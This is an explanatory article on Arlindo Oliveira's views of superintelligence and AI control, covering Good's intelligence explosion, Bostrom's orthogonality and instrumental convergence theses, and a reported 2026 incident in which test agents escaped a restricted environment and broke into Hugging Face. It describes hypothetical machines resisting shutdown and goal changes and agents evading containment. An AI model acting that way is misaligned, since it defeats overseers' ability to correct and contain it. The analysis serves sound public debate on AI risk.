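# Arlindo Oliveira on superintelligence and existential risk from advanced AI

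## Who is Arlindo Oliveira, and what is the argument about superintelligence?

Arlindo Oliveira (born 1963) is a Portuguese computer scientist who researches machine learning, algorithms and computational biology. He is a distinguished professor at Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, and president of INESC, a Portuguese institute for systems and computer engineering. He also writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. In some of this writing, he considers whether people can build a superintelligence, an intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and whether they could keep control of it. Both questions predate his work on them. The mathematician I. J. Good put the first in its usual form in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much the same for the second in 2014.

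### Career and writings

Oliveira took his first degrees at Técnico and finished a doctorate in machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994, according to a brochure by Instituto Superior Técnico (2020). The *Curriculum Vitae* from Caixa Geral de Depósitos, the bank on whose board he sits, lists the doctorate at Técnico instead. That looks like a mistake, since the Lisbon Academy of Sciences' *Arlindo L. Oliveira* also gives Berkeley.

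Back in Lisbon he worked on the automatic design of electronic circuits and later on computational biology, where his group's research led to a start-up, HeartGenetics. He helped found the laboratory INESC-ID in 2000, led it from 2004 to 2009, and was president of Técnico from January 2012 to December 2019. According to the bank's list, he was general coordinator of Portugal's national AI strategy from July to December 2023. INESC-ID's *Arlindo Oliveira and the Future of AI* (2025) reported that in January 2025 he became chair of the committee that monitors the country's National AI Agenda.

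Oliveira's *The Digital Mind* (MIT Press, 2017) is about brains, computers and the minds that either might support. Bellantoni's review summarizes its thesis as the claim that having a mind depends on how a system processes information, and that the system need not be biological. Instituto Superior Técnico's press published the Portuguese edition, *Mentes Digitais*. A shorter essay, *Inteligência Artificial*, followed from the Fundação Francisco Manuel dos Santos, and Oliveira presented it at Técnico on 30 January 2019. *Intelligence is a dominant trait*, the school's English report of the event, reports him as saying that "if we go extinct, it will be a result of intelligence". He was speaking of intelligence "whether it is artificial or not", so the remark is broader than a warning about machines.

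The same foundation published his book *A Inteligência Artificial Generativa*, about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. At the end of January 2025, an INESC-ID article described it as newly released. Oliveira announced the English translation a year later in a blog post, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of the words the INESC-ID article presents as his came from a chatbot that runs on the book's contents, so quotations from the article should be treated with care.

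He also writes opinion articles for the Lisbon newspaper Público. One of them, "Papagaios estocásticos ou os cientistas do futuro?" ("Stochastic parrots or the scientists of the future?"), is about whether language models can create new knowledge. According to INESC-ID's summary, *The Scientists of the future?*, Oliveira reports that experts disagree. Instituto Superior Técnico's summary, *AI and future knowledge*, emphasizes his argument that AI may soon surpass human scientists at creating knowledge. That summary dates the article to 1 September but gives no year.

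### Good's intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the flexibility and range of human intelligence. A program that only reads medical scans is "narrow" AI, however well it reads them. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI, though writers differ on how far. Under the glossary to Russell, Domingos and colleagues' *Inteligência Artificial*, a 2019 collection from the Lisbon arts centre Culturgest that shares its title with Oliveira's book, a machine need only be superior to human intelligence. Oliveira's own essay in that collection defines superintelligence as an intelligence "much more powerful and general" than the human one (translated from Portuguese). Bostrom's definition is similar. The stricter definition is the relevant one here, because a machine slightly cleverer than a person would not obviously transform anything.

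In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) proposed that people would not have to get from the first kind of machine to the second themselves.

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can.
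4. Those machines would be better designers still, so the process repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's version of the idea to 1959 and notes that Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. In the Culturgest essay, Oliveira called Good's idea "not absurd".

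Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault once an ultraintelligent machine exists, but they give no reason to think that anyone can build the first one. Whether an "explosion" would follow depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how long each takes to design, and Good's premises don't specify either.

A small calculation makes the dependence visible. It is an illustration only, and not Oliveira's. Suppose that each generation of machine is twice as capable as the one before, that the first takes one year to design, and that each later generation takes r times as long as its predecessor. The time needed for n generations is then

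1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ years,

which equals (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) whenever r is not 1. With r = 0.5 the design times are a year, six months, three months and so on. Their sum creeps towards two years and never passes it, however many generations there are. With r = 1 a new generation arrives every year. With r above 1 the wait keeps growing.

| r | Time to design the tenth generation | Total for ten generations | Capability after t years (start = 1) |
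|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 17 hours | just under 2 years | 2/(2 − t), for t below 2 |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 2ᵗ |
| 1.5 | about 38 years | about 113 years | roughly (1 + t/2) to the power 1.71 |

Ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024 in every row. The rows differ only in whether this takes two years, a decade or more than a century. The last column gives a smooth curve through the moments when each new machine is ready. "Steady" progress at r = 1 still means that capability doubles every year. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, but capability still grows without limit, and on the smooth curve it gains more each year than the year before.

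The example treats capability as a single number and assumes that every generation brings the same proportional gain and that r never changes. It also leaves out factories, experiments and electricity. At r = 0.5, the twentieth machine would have a design time of about one minute, which is too short to make a chip or run a test. So r could stay that low only for a while. The practical question is how far capability would rise before something pushed r back up.

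Bostrom's own formula has the same form. Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, that in the formula, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If that ratio rises in proportion to intelligence, each doubling takes the same time and r is 1. For r to fall below 1, the ratio must rise faster than intelligence. Bostrom expects a sharp change at the "crossover point", where the system starts to do most of the improving itself.

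Brundage collects several doubts about this. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. If that holds for AI, a machine that multiplies research effort would lower r by less than expected. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is many separate mental skills, so no single improvement would raise all of it, and one project could not get far ahead of the rest of the world. His point is less about the speed of progress than about who benefits, since many competing systems might improve together. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, raised the possibility in 2015 of a "wall" of growing complexity. Such a wall would shrink the gain from each generation, and capability could level off whatever the value of r. Bostrom himself allowed that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". These are open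 empirical questions, and a fast explosion is one of several possibilities.

### Bostrom's case for solving control first

Good addressed the danger with a single condition, that the machine be docile. Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, devoted much of *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) to why it might not be. He had already published the two central claims in a journal article, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012).

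The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible. He admits small exceptions, such as that a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, but none that would automatically make a highly capable machine benevolent. He adds that a goal like calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values.

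His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain intermediate steps would help such machines reach their final goals, whatever those goals are. A machine built to calculate pi cannot do so once it is shut down, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. It also has a reason to stop people from rewriting its goals, because a future version with other goals would calculate fewer digits. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources would help it too. Modest goals offer less protection than they seem to. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification.

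To the machine, people are possible obstacles and matter it could use for something else. It cooperates with them while their cooperation is useful. If it predicts that a world without people would yield more digits of pi, it may stop cooperating, possibly without any warning in its earlier behaviour. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists another premise that the conclusion needs, which is that a superintelligence would be able to take control of the Earth's resources. If all these premises hold, existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. The claim is only that catastrophe could well happen if nobody takes effective precautions.

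The control problem, how to ensure that a machine more capable than people does what they want, therefore needs an answer before the machine exists. In announcing the book, the Oxford Martin School (2014) described humanity's one advantage: "we get to make the first move". A machine that already outclasses its makers, and has reasons to protect its goals, would be hard to correct.

Bostrom divides the possible answers into capability control and motivation selection, and an essay at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) presents the two together. Capability control limits what a machine can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world, restricting its speed or information, or installing tripwires that shut it down if it shows signs of dangerous behaviour. Motivation selection shapes its goals, for example by writing them out directly, keeping them narrow, or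 giving the machine a procedure for working out what people would value on reflection.

Bostrom puts his main hope in shaping the machine's motivation. Limits on capability work only if the machine can't find a way around them, and a superintelligence would probably find ways that its guards had missed. But goals are hard to state. Brundage cites an example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, in which a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips, satisfying the instruction to the letter. Brundage also faults the book on this point because none of its better proposals was detailed enough to put into practice soon.

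One serious objection, concerning orthogonality, is that a machine that surpassed people at everything would surely surpass them in wisdom, and would see that turning the planet into paperclips is stupid. People weigh many conflicting aims and revise them as circumstances change. A system that cannot do this is worse than people at something important, so it hardly counts as superintelligent.

Bostrom replies that this builds good judgement about ends into the word "intelligence", while the danger comes from skill at means. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. The man's preferences may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly around them. Bostrom also draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, a machine might learn every truth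 about what people value and have no motive to act on it. The thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if moral knowledge motivates whoever fully grasps it, a machine might have stronger desires that override that motivation, or lack whatever faculty a full grasp requires.

The reply succeeds as an argument about what is possible, because a powerful planner with a foolish goal would be just as powerful even if it were not called "superintelligent". The likelihood of such a machine is a separate question, on which Bostrom relies on the claim that crude goals are easier to build than humane ones. He made that claim in 2012, before companies began training large language models on vast amounts of human writing, and only experience with real systems can test it.

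## Does Oliveira think superintelligence is possible?

Oliveira thinks superintelligence is possible in principle, though his confidence that anyone will build it has gone up and down. He has given more attention to whether a machine could match a human mind at all than to Good's argument, which starts with a machine that already surpasses people.

### Digital minds in 2017

According to Bellantoni, Oliveira holds in *The Digital Mind* that brains, cells and transistors work in similar ways because they all execute algorithms, or series of instructions. He bases his thesis that a mind need not be biological on this similarity. The route to a non-biological mind that Bellantoni describes is whole-brain emulation, in which researchers would map a brain in detail and run the map as a program.

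The book identifies three obstacles to emulating the brain. First, emulation would need enormous computing power, which Oliveira thought might still be several decades away even with exponential growth. Second, it would need a great deal of energy. Third, researchers understand little about how the brain works, and Bellantoni suspects this may prove the hardest obstacle. Exponential growth in computing helps with the first and perhaps the second, but it does little for the third because a faster computer doesn't correct a wrong model of the brain.

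Accounts differ on how sure Oliveira was that digital minds would exist. In the abstract of his April 2017 talk, *Digital Minds*, he said he would discuss "the possibility" that advances in computing would let people create them. A month later, Instituto Superior Técnico's *Professor Arlindo Oliveira launches a book on digital minds* reported his view that they "will come into existence". The publisher's description, on the podcast site New Books Network, says he finds it "difficult to argue that they will not". The two firmer versions come from publicity for the book, so the abstract is probably the safer guide to how he would have put it to other scientists.

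A digital mind is not necessarily a superintelligence, since a perfect emulation of a person would be only as clever as that person. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book in June 2017, noticed that Oliveira used the word "speculation" for the singularity but not for conscious AI. The singularity is a hypothetical event in which a superintelligence speeds up technological progress beyond what people can understand or predict. Consistent with Clegg's observation, East Carolina University's library catalogue lists the last of the book's twelve chapters as "Speculations".

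Clegg gave the book three stars. He found the later chapters stimulating and the introductory ones plodding, and complained that Oliveira was too quick to dismiss other people's views. His main example is the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks consciousness has a quantum component. Oliveira called him an "undercover dualist", meaning someone who secretly believes the mind is separate from matter. Clegg is right that this is unfair, because a quantum process is as physical as any other. Penrose's view matters to Oliveira's argument because if the brain depends on physics that no computer can calculate, as Penrose believes, running a map of the brain as a program would not reproduce the mind.

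Bellantoni also reports that Oliveira expected digital minds to have experiences radically unlike human ones, and noted that the Turing test uses people as its standard. A machine passes the test if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, so a brilliant but alien mind might fail. This makes the test a poor way to detect a superintelligence.

### Brains, transistors and a refusal to give a date

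Oliveira set out the reasoning in his own words in June 2018, in *Inteligência Artificial: oportunidades e desafios*, a talk to an audience that he took to be mostly lawyers. (Quotations from it here are translations from Portuguese.) His case that machines can be intelligent has two premises:

1. Any computation that one computer can do, another can do too, given enough memory and time.
2. The human brain is a computer.

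It follows that a machine can do whatever computation a brain does. The first premise is a mathematical result that goes back to Alan Turing. Penrose rejects the second, and Oliveira passed over it quickly, telling his listeners that they could look up the mathematical questions elsewhere. The argument also holds only "given enough time", so a machine could satisfy it and still be too slow to be useful.

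He therefore compared the speed of processors and brains, using a comparison he traced to the mathematician John von Neumann. A modern processor had about a billion transistors, each taking about a nanosecond per operation, which gives at most 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ operations a second. The brain has about a million times as many synapses, the connections between nerve cells, but each is about a million times slower, so the total is again 10¹⁵ × 10³ = 10¹⁸. If speed can make up for numbers, the two have comparable raw capacity.

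Oliveira added that this does not help, because nobody knows how the brain does its processing. Scientists could simulate only small pieces of brain, usually from animals such as rats, and only inefficiently. They were still far from a complete simulation of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The only mapping method that was detailed enough destroyed the brain, because it involved slicing it up, examining the slices under electron microscopes and rebuilding the network by computer. He still maintained that nothing fundamental stood in the way. The inefficiency of simulation also explains why his book put adequate computing power decades away even though a single chip already seemed to match the brain.

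He was careful about timing and cited Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. He then showed a graph of the total number of transistors ever made. On an exponential curve, the sharp upturn always seems to be happening now. For instance, if the total doubles every two years, half of all transistors ever made are less than two years old at any date. He argued that technology in general behaves like this, so each decade brings faster change than the one before.

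Oliveira's own opening story is a reason to be wary of extrapolating from his graph. In 1898, people expected horse manure to bury the streets of London and New York because they assumed that the trend in horses would continue. Then the internal combustion engine replaced the horses. Oliveira told the story to show how badly people predict technology, but a trend in transistors can break too. Transistor counts also measure only hardware, and the obstacle he took most seriously was a lack of knowledge.

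Oliveira said that nobody today knows how to build a system as flexible as the human brain, but that this is different from claiming nobody will know in 10, 20 or 30 years. He said, "I am not predicting a date here".

Oliveira turned to superintelligence near the end of the talk and introduced it as speculation. He saw no strong reason to believe that the scale of intelligence stops at humans. People like to place bacteria at the bottom, cats somewhere in between and themselves at the top, but they might be in the middle. Earlier he had given the example of a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found techniques that people had missed in three thousand years of play. This shows that there is room above human level in Go, but not how much there is in science or politics.

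He suggested that a more intelligent system might arise if Google developed into a kind of global intelligence with access to all data, or if engineers ran simulated human brains much faster than real ones. Following Good, he described a machine with human flexibility and greater speed as the last invention people would have to make. He added that such a machine would be easy to copy.

Oliveira was close to Bostrom on whether a superintelligence could exist. Bostrom goes from this point to the control problem, whereas Oliveira went on to ask whether society might one day do better to hand such systems some of its functions, including regulation and setting political goals. For further reading, he recommended Ray Kurzweil, who has written at length about the singularity, and *Life 3.0*, for what might happen over many decades or centuries.

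### The 2019 essay, argument by argument

A year later he was more guarded. Much of his essay "Artificial general intelligence: science fiction or future reality?" (title translated), in the Culturgest collection by Russell and colleagues, makes the sceptic's case.

Oliveira began with the systems of the day, which could recognize faces, analyse contracts and win board games. He compared them to idiots savants, people with one extraordinary skill and little ability otherwise. A program that finds cancer in scans can do only that. It does not understand what a diagnosis means for the patient, and does not care if someone switches it off. He concluded that no such system is truly intelligent in the normal sense of the word.

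There was also no obvious path from these programs to AGI. Oliveira doubted it was obvious that anyone should look for one, since specialized tools might give people everything they want. He also reported that many scientists believe human-like intelligence needs a body that interacts with the world, but noted that this would rule out only a computer on a desk, not a robot. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist interviewed in the same collection, found little evidence for the belief. Nearly all the progress in perception and speech recognition had come from systems without bodies, and people who lack one or more of the usual senses think perfectly well.

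Oliveira wrote that AGI may never exist, and that people might have only highly skilled but inflexible systems for decades or even centuries. But he also argued that not knowing how to build something doesn't guarantee that nobody ever will. A hundred years earlier, he pointed out, people had no transistors, atomic bombs or internet, and lacked even the concepts to discuss them.

This history proves little, because it lists only things that did arrive and leaves out those that never have, such as perpetual motion machines. His case is stronger where he mentions the brain. Evolution has already produced general intelligence from ordinary matter, whereas there is no example of perpetual motion. So there is at least one way to produce general intelligence, and researchers may come to understand that way and use it.

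He thought an even stronger argument was that engineers might get the same results by quite different means, without understanding exactly how the brain works. This is a change of emphasis from *The Digital Mind*. Ignorance of the brain is perhaps the worst of the three obstacles to emulation, but it may hardly matter for a system that learns in its own way from data. However, the brain is weaker evidence that such a system would work, because it shows only that its own method does.

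That led him to Good's intelligence explosion, which he considered "not absurd", and the superintelligence it might produce. He did not examine how fast such a process would run or what might stop it. He gave no timescale beyond a general remark that what is impossible today may be possible in a decade and real in two. He then warned that technology forecasts have often been badly wrong, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

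The essay's practical conclusion is that even a remote chance of AGI justifies very special attention, because its effects on society and the economy would be so deep. He made this argument without saying how likely AGI is, and it is worth checking whether he could. Suppose AGI has probability p of arriving. Call the harm it would do to an unprepared society L, the share of that harm that preparation would prevent e, and the cost of preparing c. Preparing is worthwhile if

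p × e × L > c, or in other words p > c/(e × L).

Suppose, with made-up figures, that preparing costs $1, the harm would be $1,000,000, and preparing would prevent a tenth of it. Preparing is then worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 100,000. So Oliveira needed only to assume that the probability is above some very low threshold, not to estimate it. He also had to assume, though he did not say so in the essay, that the harm would be large and that thinking about it early would reduce it.

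The weakness of this reasoning is that it applies to many remote disasters, and nobody can give all of them special attention. In the same collection, the researcher André Martins agreed that machines would not surpass people soon, but thought the more imminent dangers lay in misuse by people who overrate AI and don't understand its flaws. Deciding between that worry and Oliveira's would require at least a rough estimate of p and a date for AGI, because most of the preparation can wait if AGI is three centuries away. Oliveira's argument is enough to justify the philosophical discussion he was defending, because discussion takes few resources. Measures with a higher c would need a higher p to justify them.

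### Language models and new knowledge

The essay came before ChatGPT, which made large language models famous in late 2022. These models learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can write, translate and program without separate training for each task, which makes the comparison with idiots savants harder to defend.

Oliveira did not at first treat language models as minds. In a March 2024 interview for Mais Educativa's *A relação Homem vs. Máquina*, he said that people's use of language is bound up with their plans, goals and motivations, while the models have none of these and no consciousness, emotions or free will. He was describing the models of that time, and his description does not imply that a system without consciousness must be less capable than a person. Bostrom uses a definition of intelligence as skill at reaching goals, and a machine could have that skill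 without feeling anything.

Oliveira's Público article of September 2025 takes up the phrase "stochastic parrots", which critics use to say that language models string words together by probability without understanding them. Summaries of the article by his two institutions differ on how soon he thinks machines may outdo human scientists. Instituto Superior Técnico says "in the near future", while INESC-ID quotes his central question, which is about systems of the "(near or far) future". The quotation is better evidence than the paraphrase, so the article is weak support for any claim that he expects this soon. Both summaries mention close collaboration between human and digital scientists.

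Oliveira does not seem to think that calling a language model "stochastic" settles what it can do. INESC-ID's *Arlindo Oliveira addresses machine learning, AI and societal change on "Despolariza"* (2026), a notice about a podcast interview, quotes him as saying, "The human brain is also a statistical machine." If brains work by statistics and still discover things, working by statistics cannot by itself prevent a language model from doing the same. The parrot objection would have to rest on some other difference, such as the lack of goals he pointed to in 2024.

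The subject of the Público article bears directly on superintelligence because designing better AI is scientific work. A machine that surpassed human scientists in general would presumably also surpass them at designing AI, as Good's argument requires. Oliveira does not forecast this in his later remarks. In a September 2026 interview for RTP's *Investigador português admite riscos conceptuais da IA e apela à regulamentação* (2026), he described one warning about AI risk as part of "a vast spectrum of opinions" (translated), from the most conservative to those in which the danger has a reasonable probability.

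In the 2019 essay, Oliveira called it unthinkable for a machine of the time to discover the theory of relativity, write the Portuguese national epic *Os Lusíadas*, or compose Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. He added that nobody could guarantee such feats would stay out of reach forever. Six years later, according to Instituto Superior Técnico, he saw signs that language models could make genuinely new discoveries.

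In 2019 Oliveira thought a machine might one day be able to create knowledge that nobody had before, though he described AGI as very distant. If the signs he saw in 2025 were sound, he was right not to say "never", and "very distant" may have been too pessimistic.

His examples require more than a new result, though. Einstein had to work out which question to ask, and physicists then had to test his answer against observations. No formal test can show that an epic poem or a symphony is good. A superintelligence would have to greatly exceed people in virtually every domain, including those where answers are hard to check.

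## How serious does he think the risk of losing control of AI is?

Oliveira accepts that people could lose control of AI, but in his reported comments he does not call this likely. When interviewers ask about the dangers of AI more broadly, he tends to name social ones such as disinformation and lost jobs. His most detailed argument about control dates from 2019 and concerns the technical difficulty of writing a moral rule into a machine that learns from examples.

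### Moral rules in machines that learn

Azevedo interviewed Oliveira for the Lisbon newspaper Expresso in February 2019, in an article titled *É muito difícil introduzir regras morais na inteligência artificial* ("It is very difficult to introduce moral rules into artificial intelligence"). Quotations from it are translated. Azevedo asked whether research on machine ethics was the right way to solve the problems that had arisen with AI.

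Oliveira answered that clear moral rules suit symbolic AI, the approach that dominated the field for decades. Programmers write down what a symbolic system should do, so a moral rule is one more instruction. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human, are rules for a machine of this kind. But Oliveira said that purely symbolic systems usually cope badly with real-world uncertainty, even when they only have to drive a car.

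Most modern AI systems learn from many examples rather than follow written rules. Engineers adjust a neural network until its outputs fit the examples. This produces a mass of numerical settings, no single one of which corresponds to a sentence like "do not harm people". Oliveira said, "There is no place in these systems to write and impose rules", and compared the problem to squaring the circle.

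His main example was a system that selects job candidates. Its developers give it a long record of people the company hired, including their CVs, their characteristics, and whether they did well or badly, were promoted or lost the job. The system learns from this record to pick the "right" people. No one can insert the rule "do not select by race" anywhere in the process, and the record may show that the company did select by race.

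An invented example shows why deleting race from the record does not solve the problem. Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 equally qualified people from group B applied for jobs, and that managers hired 60 from A and 30 from B. Of the A applicants, 80 went to school X and 20 to school Y. Of the B applicants, 20 went to X and 80 to Y. The managers ignored schools when hiring. The company now trains a system to estimate how likely the old managers would have been to hire each candidate. It then fills 90 posts with the highest scorers from 200 new applicants with the same make-up.

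If the system has data on group, everyone in A scores 60% and everyone in B scores 30%, so all 90 posts go to members of A. If the developers remove group from the data but keep school, graduates of X score (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3)/100 = 54%, and graduates of Y score (20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.3)/100 = 36%. All the posts then go to graduates of X, four in five of whom belong to A.

| Who chooses | Hired from A | Hired from B |
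|---|---|---|
| The old managers | 60 | 30 |
| The system, with data on group | 90 | 0 |
| The system, with data on school only | about 72 | about 18 |
| The system, with a separate ranking for each group | 45 | 45 |

Even without data on group membership, the system discriminates more than the managers did, because ranking turns a moderate difference in score into a strict order.

The last row shows a limit to Oliveira's claim. The company can rank the groups separately without changing anything the system has learned. Developers can also penalize unequal results during training. Both methods work because hires can be counted by group, while "do not harm people" can't be reduced to a count in the same way.

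Oliveira did not say the problem was insoluble. He said researchers did not know how to combine statistical systems with high-level rules and had to discover ways to do it, "at least partially". He connected this with research on explaining what a system has learned. Developers might discover, for instance, that their hiring system never picks candidates with blue eyes and black hair. He thinks people need to know that a system has learned the rules they want, even if it does its task correctly.

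### Training on written principles

Language models have weakened part of this argument. They work with ordinary language, so developers can state a principle in words and use it in training. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced one such method, called "constitutional AI". A model criticizes its draft answers against a written list of principles and rewrites them, and the developers then train it on the rewritten answers. This is at least a partial version of what Oliveira said researchers still had to discover.

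Training makes a model more likely to act on the principles, but unlike Asimov's laws, they are not rules it has to obey. A model that behaves well in training may still behave badly in a situation unlike any it was trained on. Oliveira raised this problem in 2019 when he asked whether systems that learn to drive a car well would drive it well in all situations.

His own list of interviews, Instituto Superior Técnico's *In the Media*, gives the Expresso interview a milder English title, "It is hard to be sure AI systems will follow moral guidelines." This title has held up better than the newspaper's headline. Developers can now give a model moral guidelines, but they cannot be sure that it will follow them. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making an AI system's goals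 and behaviour fit human values) put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That figure is one person's judgement, but nobody who thought training already ensured that models follow moral guidelines would put the risk that high.

A machine that follows its instructions perfectly can also be dangerous if the instructions are wrong. In an undated interview with the law firm VdA, Oliveira imagined people 20 years from now building a very smart, expensive machine and asking it to take the actions required to stop global warming. After a few seconds, it decides to kill the human race. This would certainly stop global warming, he said, but it "was not quite what we were thinking of". Armstrong's example of the concrete coffins illustrates the same problem. Oliveira also gave a milder example in the interview, in which an AI balancing a continent's energy supply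 finds that the best method has effects nobody expected.

Oliveira therefore sees the control problem much as Bostrom does. He is less clear about how urgent it is.

### From "total" control to no "zero risk"

In March 2024, Mais Educativa asked him how much control people have over AI. "At the moment, control is total", he replied (translated). He said it was hard to predict whether people would ever lose control, but that if they did, legislation would deal with it by imposing specific rules. He did not think technology was moving too fast for humans to control, though he noted that opinions differed.

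Oliveira's description of control as "total" is hard to reconcile with what he told Expresso. If nobody can write rules into a learned system, its developers do not fully control what it does. But they decide whether it runs and what it can access, which was perhaps enough to justify the word for a chatbot that only answered questions.

His answer about legislation is weak as it stands. Laws act on people and companies, and ordering a company to control a machine does little good if the company has already lost the ability to do so. This is why Bostrom wanted to solve the problem in advance. Oliveira may have meant that lawmakers would step in at the first signs of trouble, which is more plausible. But in 2019 he had said that putting a law into practice was harder than passing it. He told Azevedo that Portugal already banned racial discrimination, but nobody knew whether employers complied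 because companies are opaque about how they hire.

By September 2026 he was more guarded, and told RTP, the Portuguese public broadcaster, that there is no "zero risk" in the safety and control of AI. RTP's summary adds "estarão protegidos", which can mean either "will be protected" or "are presumably protected", and it is unclear who or what is protected.

This is a change of tone more than a reversal. In 2024 he was speaking about the situation at the time, while in 2026 he was discussing AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. He gave the example of an agent that organizes a trip for someone by interacting with the internet, and said such agents have enough autonomy to "interact with the real world" (translated). Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on its own mistakes without a person stepping in.

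### Coxon's warning and the Hugging Face break-in

The interview followed a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself.

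Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini, who criticized it as vague. Coxon had not named a project that anyone could shut down or a time when a company's leaders ignored a warning.

What he wrote about his colleagues' beliefs is better supported. Moreira Santos reported in *"Risco catastrófico". Políticos e investigadores preocupados com alertas sobre IA* (2026) that two other Anthropic employees told the Guardian they too sincerely believe AI could exterminate all humans. But "could" is compatible with a chance of one in a thousand or one in two, so we learn little from this about how large they think the danger is.

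Oliveira placed Coxon's warning on a "vast spectrum of opinions". RTP does not report where he would place himself on it. The existence of a spectrum is also no evidence about which part of it is right.

Coxon and Oliveira may not disagree much about the present. Coxon said that AI is safe for people to use today but could one day threaten humanity, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). Oliveira admits that the risk is not zero, which is compatible with Coxon's view. They differ on how soon the danger might come and how probable it is, and Coxon has been far more definite on both.

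Oliveira also discussed recent cases in which agents "decided to talk to one another, then decided to invade other machines" (translated). Judging by the timing and his description, he was probably referring to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models under test got out of a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. Forlini thinks public anxiety over this incident helped Coxon's post spread.

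Oliveira did not think the agents had acted completely outside human control, since people had placed them in an environment to test their capabilities. He is right up to a point. People chose to run the test and set its goal, and according to DW the agent broke into Hugging Face while trying to meet that goal. It had not turned against its makers to pursue an aim of its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the two companies worked together on the investigation and repairs.

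However, the restricted environment was a form of what Bostrom calls capability control, and it failed. Another company's machines were not part of the test. The agent was pursuing the goal its testers had set, but that is not very reassuring, because Oliveira's machine for stopping global warming also pursues the goal people gave it. In both cases the problem is the means, which nobody asked for. "Not completely outside human control" is therefore a fair description of how the incident began, but it understates how much control was lost later.

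Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, was more alarmed, telling CNN that there are reasons to be scared. In Moreira Santos's account, he said that big companies are racing to make AI more intelligent and that agents are growing more powerful without anyone knowing how to control them. Part of his complaint, like Coxon's, is about competition. Oliveira's remark about the test environment does not address the possibility that a company in a hurry will test too little or release a system too early. Luís Moniz Pereira of Universidade Nova and two colleagues abroad had already warned in Expresso, beside Oliveira's 2019 interview, that the AI race could have very serious consequences if competitors neglected ethics and safety.

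### How he ranks catastrophe among the risks

No estimate by Oliveira of the probability of catastrophe has been found. He argued his case without one in his 2019 essay for Culturgest, but he may well have given one elsewhere. Instituto Superior Técnico lists two 2017 interviews that dealt with existential risk, in the newspaper Diário de Notícias and on the podcast 45 Graus, and an April 2023 podcast about the dangers of AI.

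The dangers Oliveira chooses to mention are a rough guide to his priorities, and those he named on three occasions did not include extinction or loss of control. In 2024 he told Mais Educativa that disinformation, privacy violations, and disruption of the economy and employment were significant risks. In January 2026 he listed over-reliance, deskilling, surveillance and new forms of inequality (Oliveira, 2026). Asked on the radio station TSF about machines replacing human thought, he warned that people might become lazy, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *An unexpected risk associated with the use of AI?*

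The most likely reading is that he regards catastrophe as possible and worth preparing for, but gives more attention to harms that are closer and better understood. It would be rash to conclude that he thinks such a disaster has almost no chance of happening, because Mais Educativa asked about disinformation and the January essay answered a long question about how people can stay resilient. But that question also asked what new vulnerabilities might arise, so he could have mentioned loss of control there if it had been among his main worries.

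### Machines as descendants

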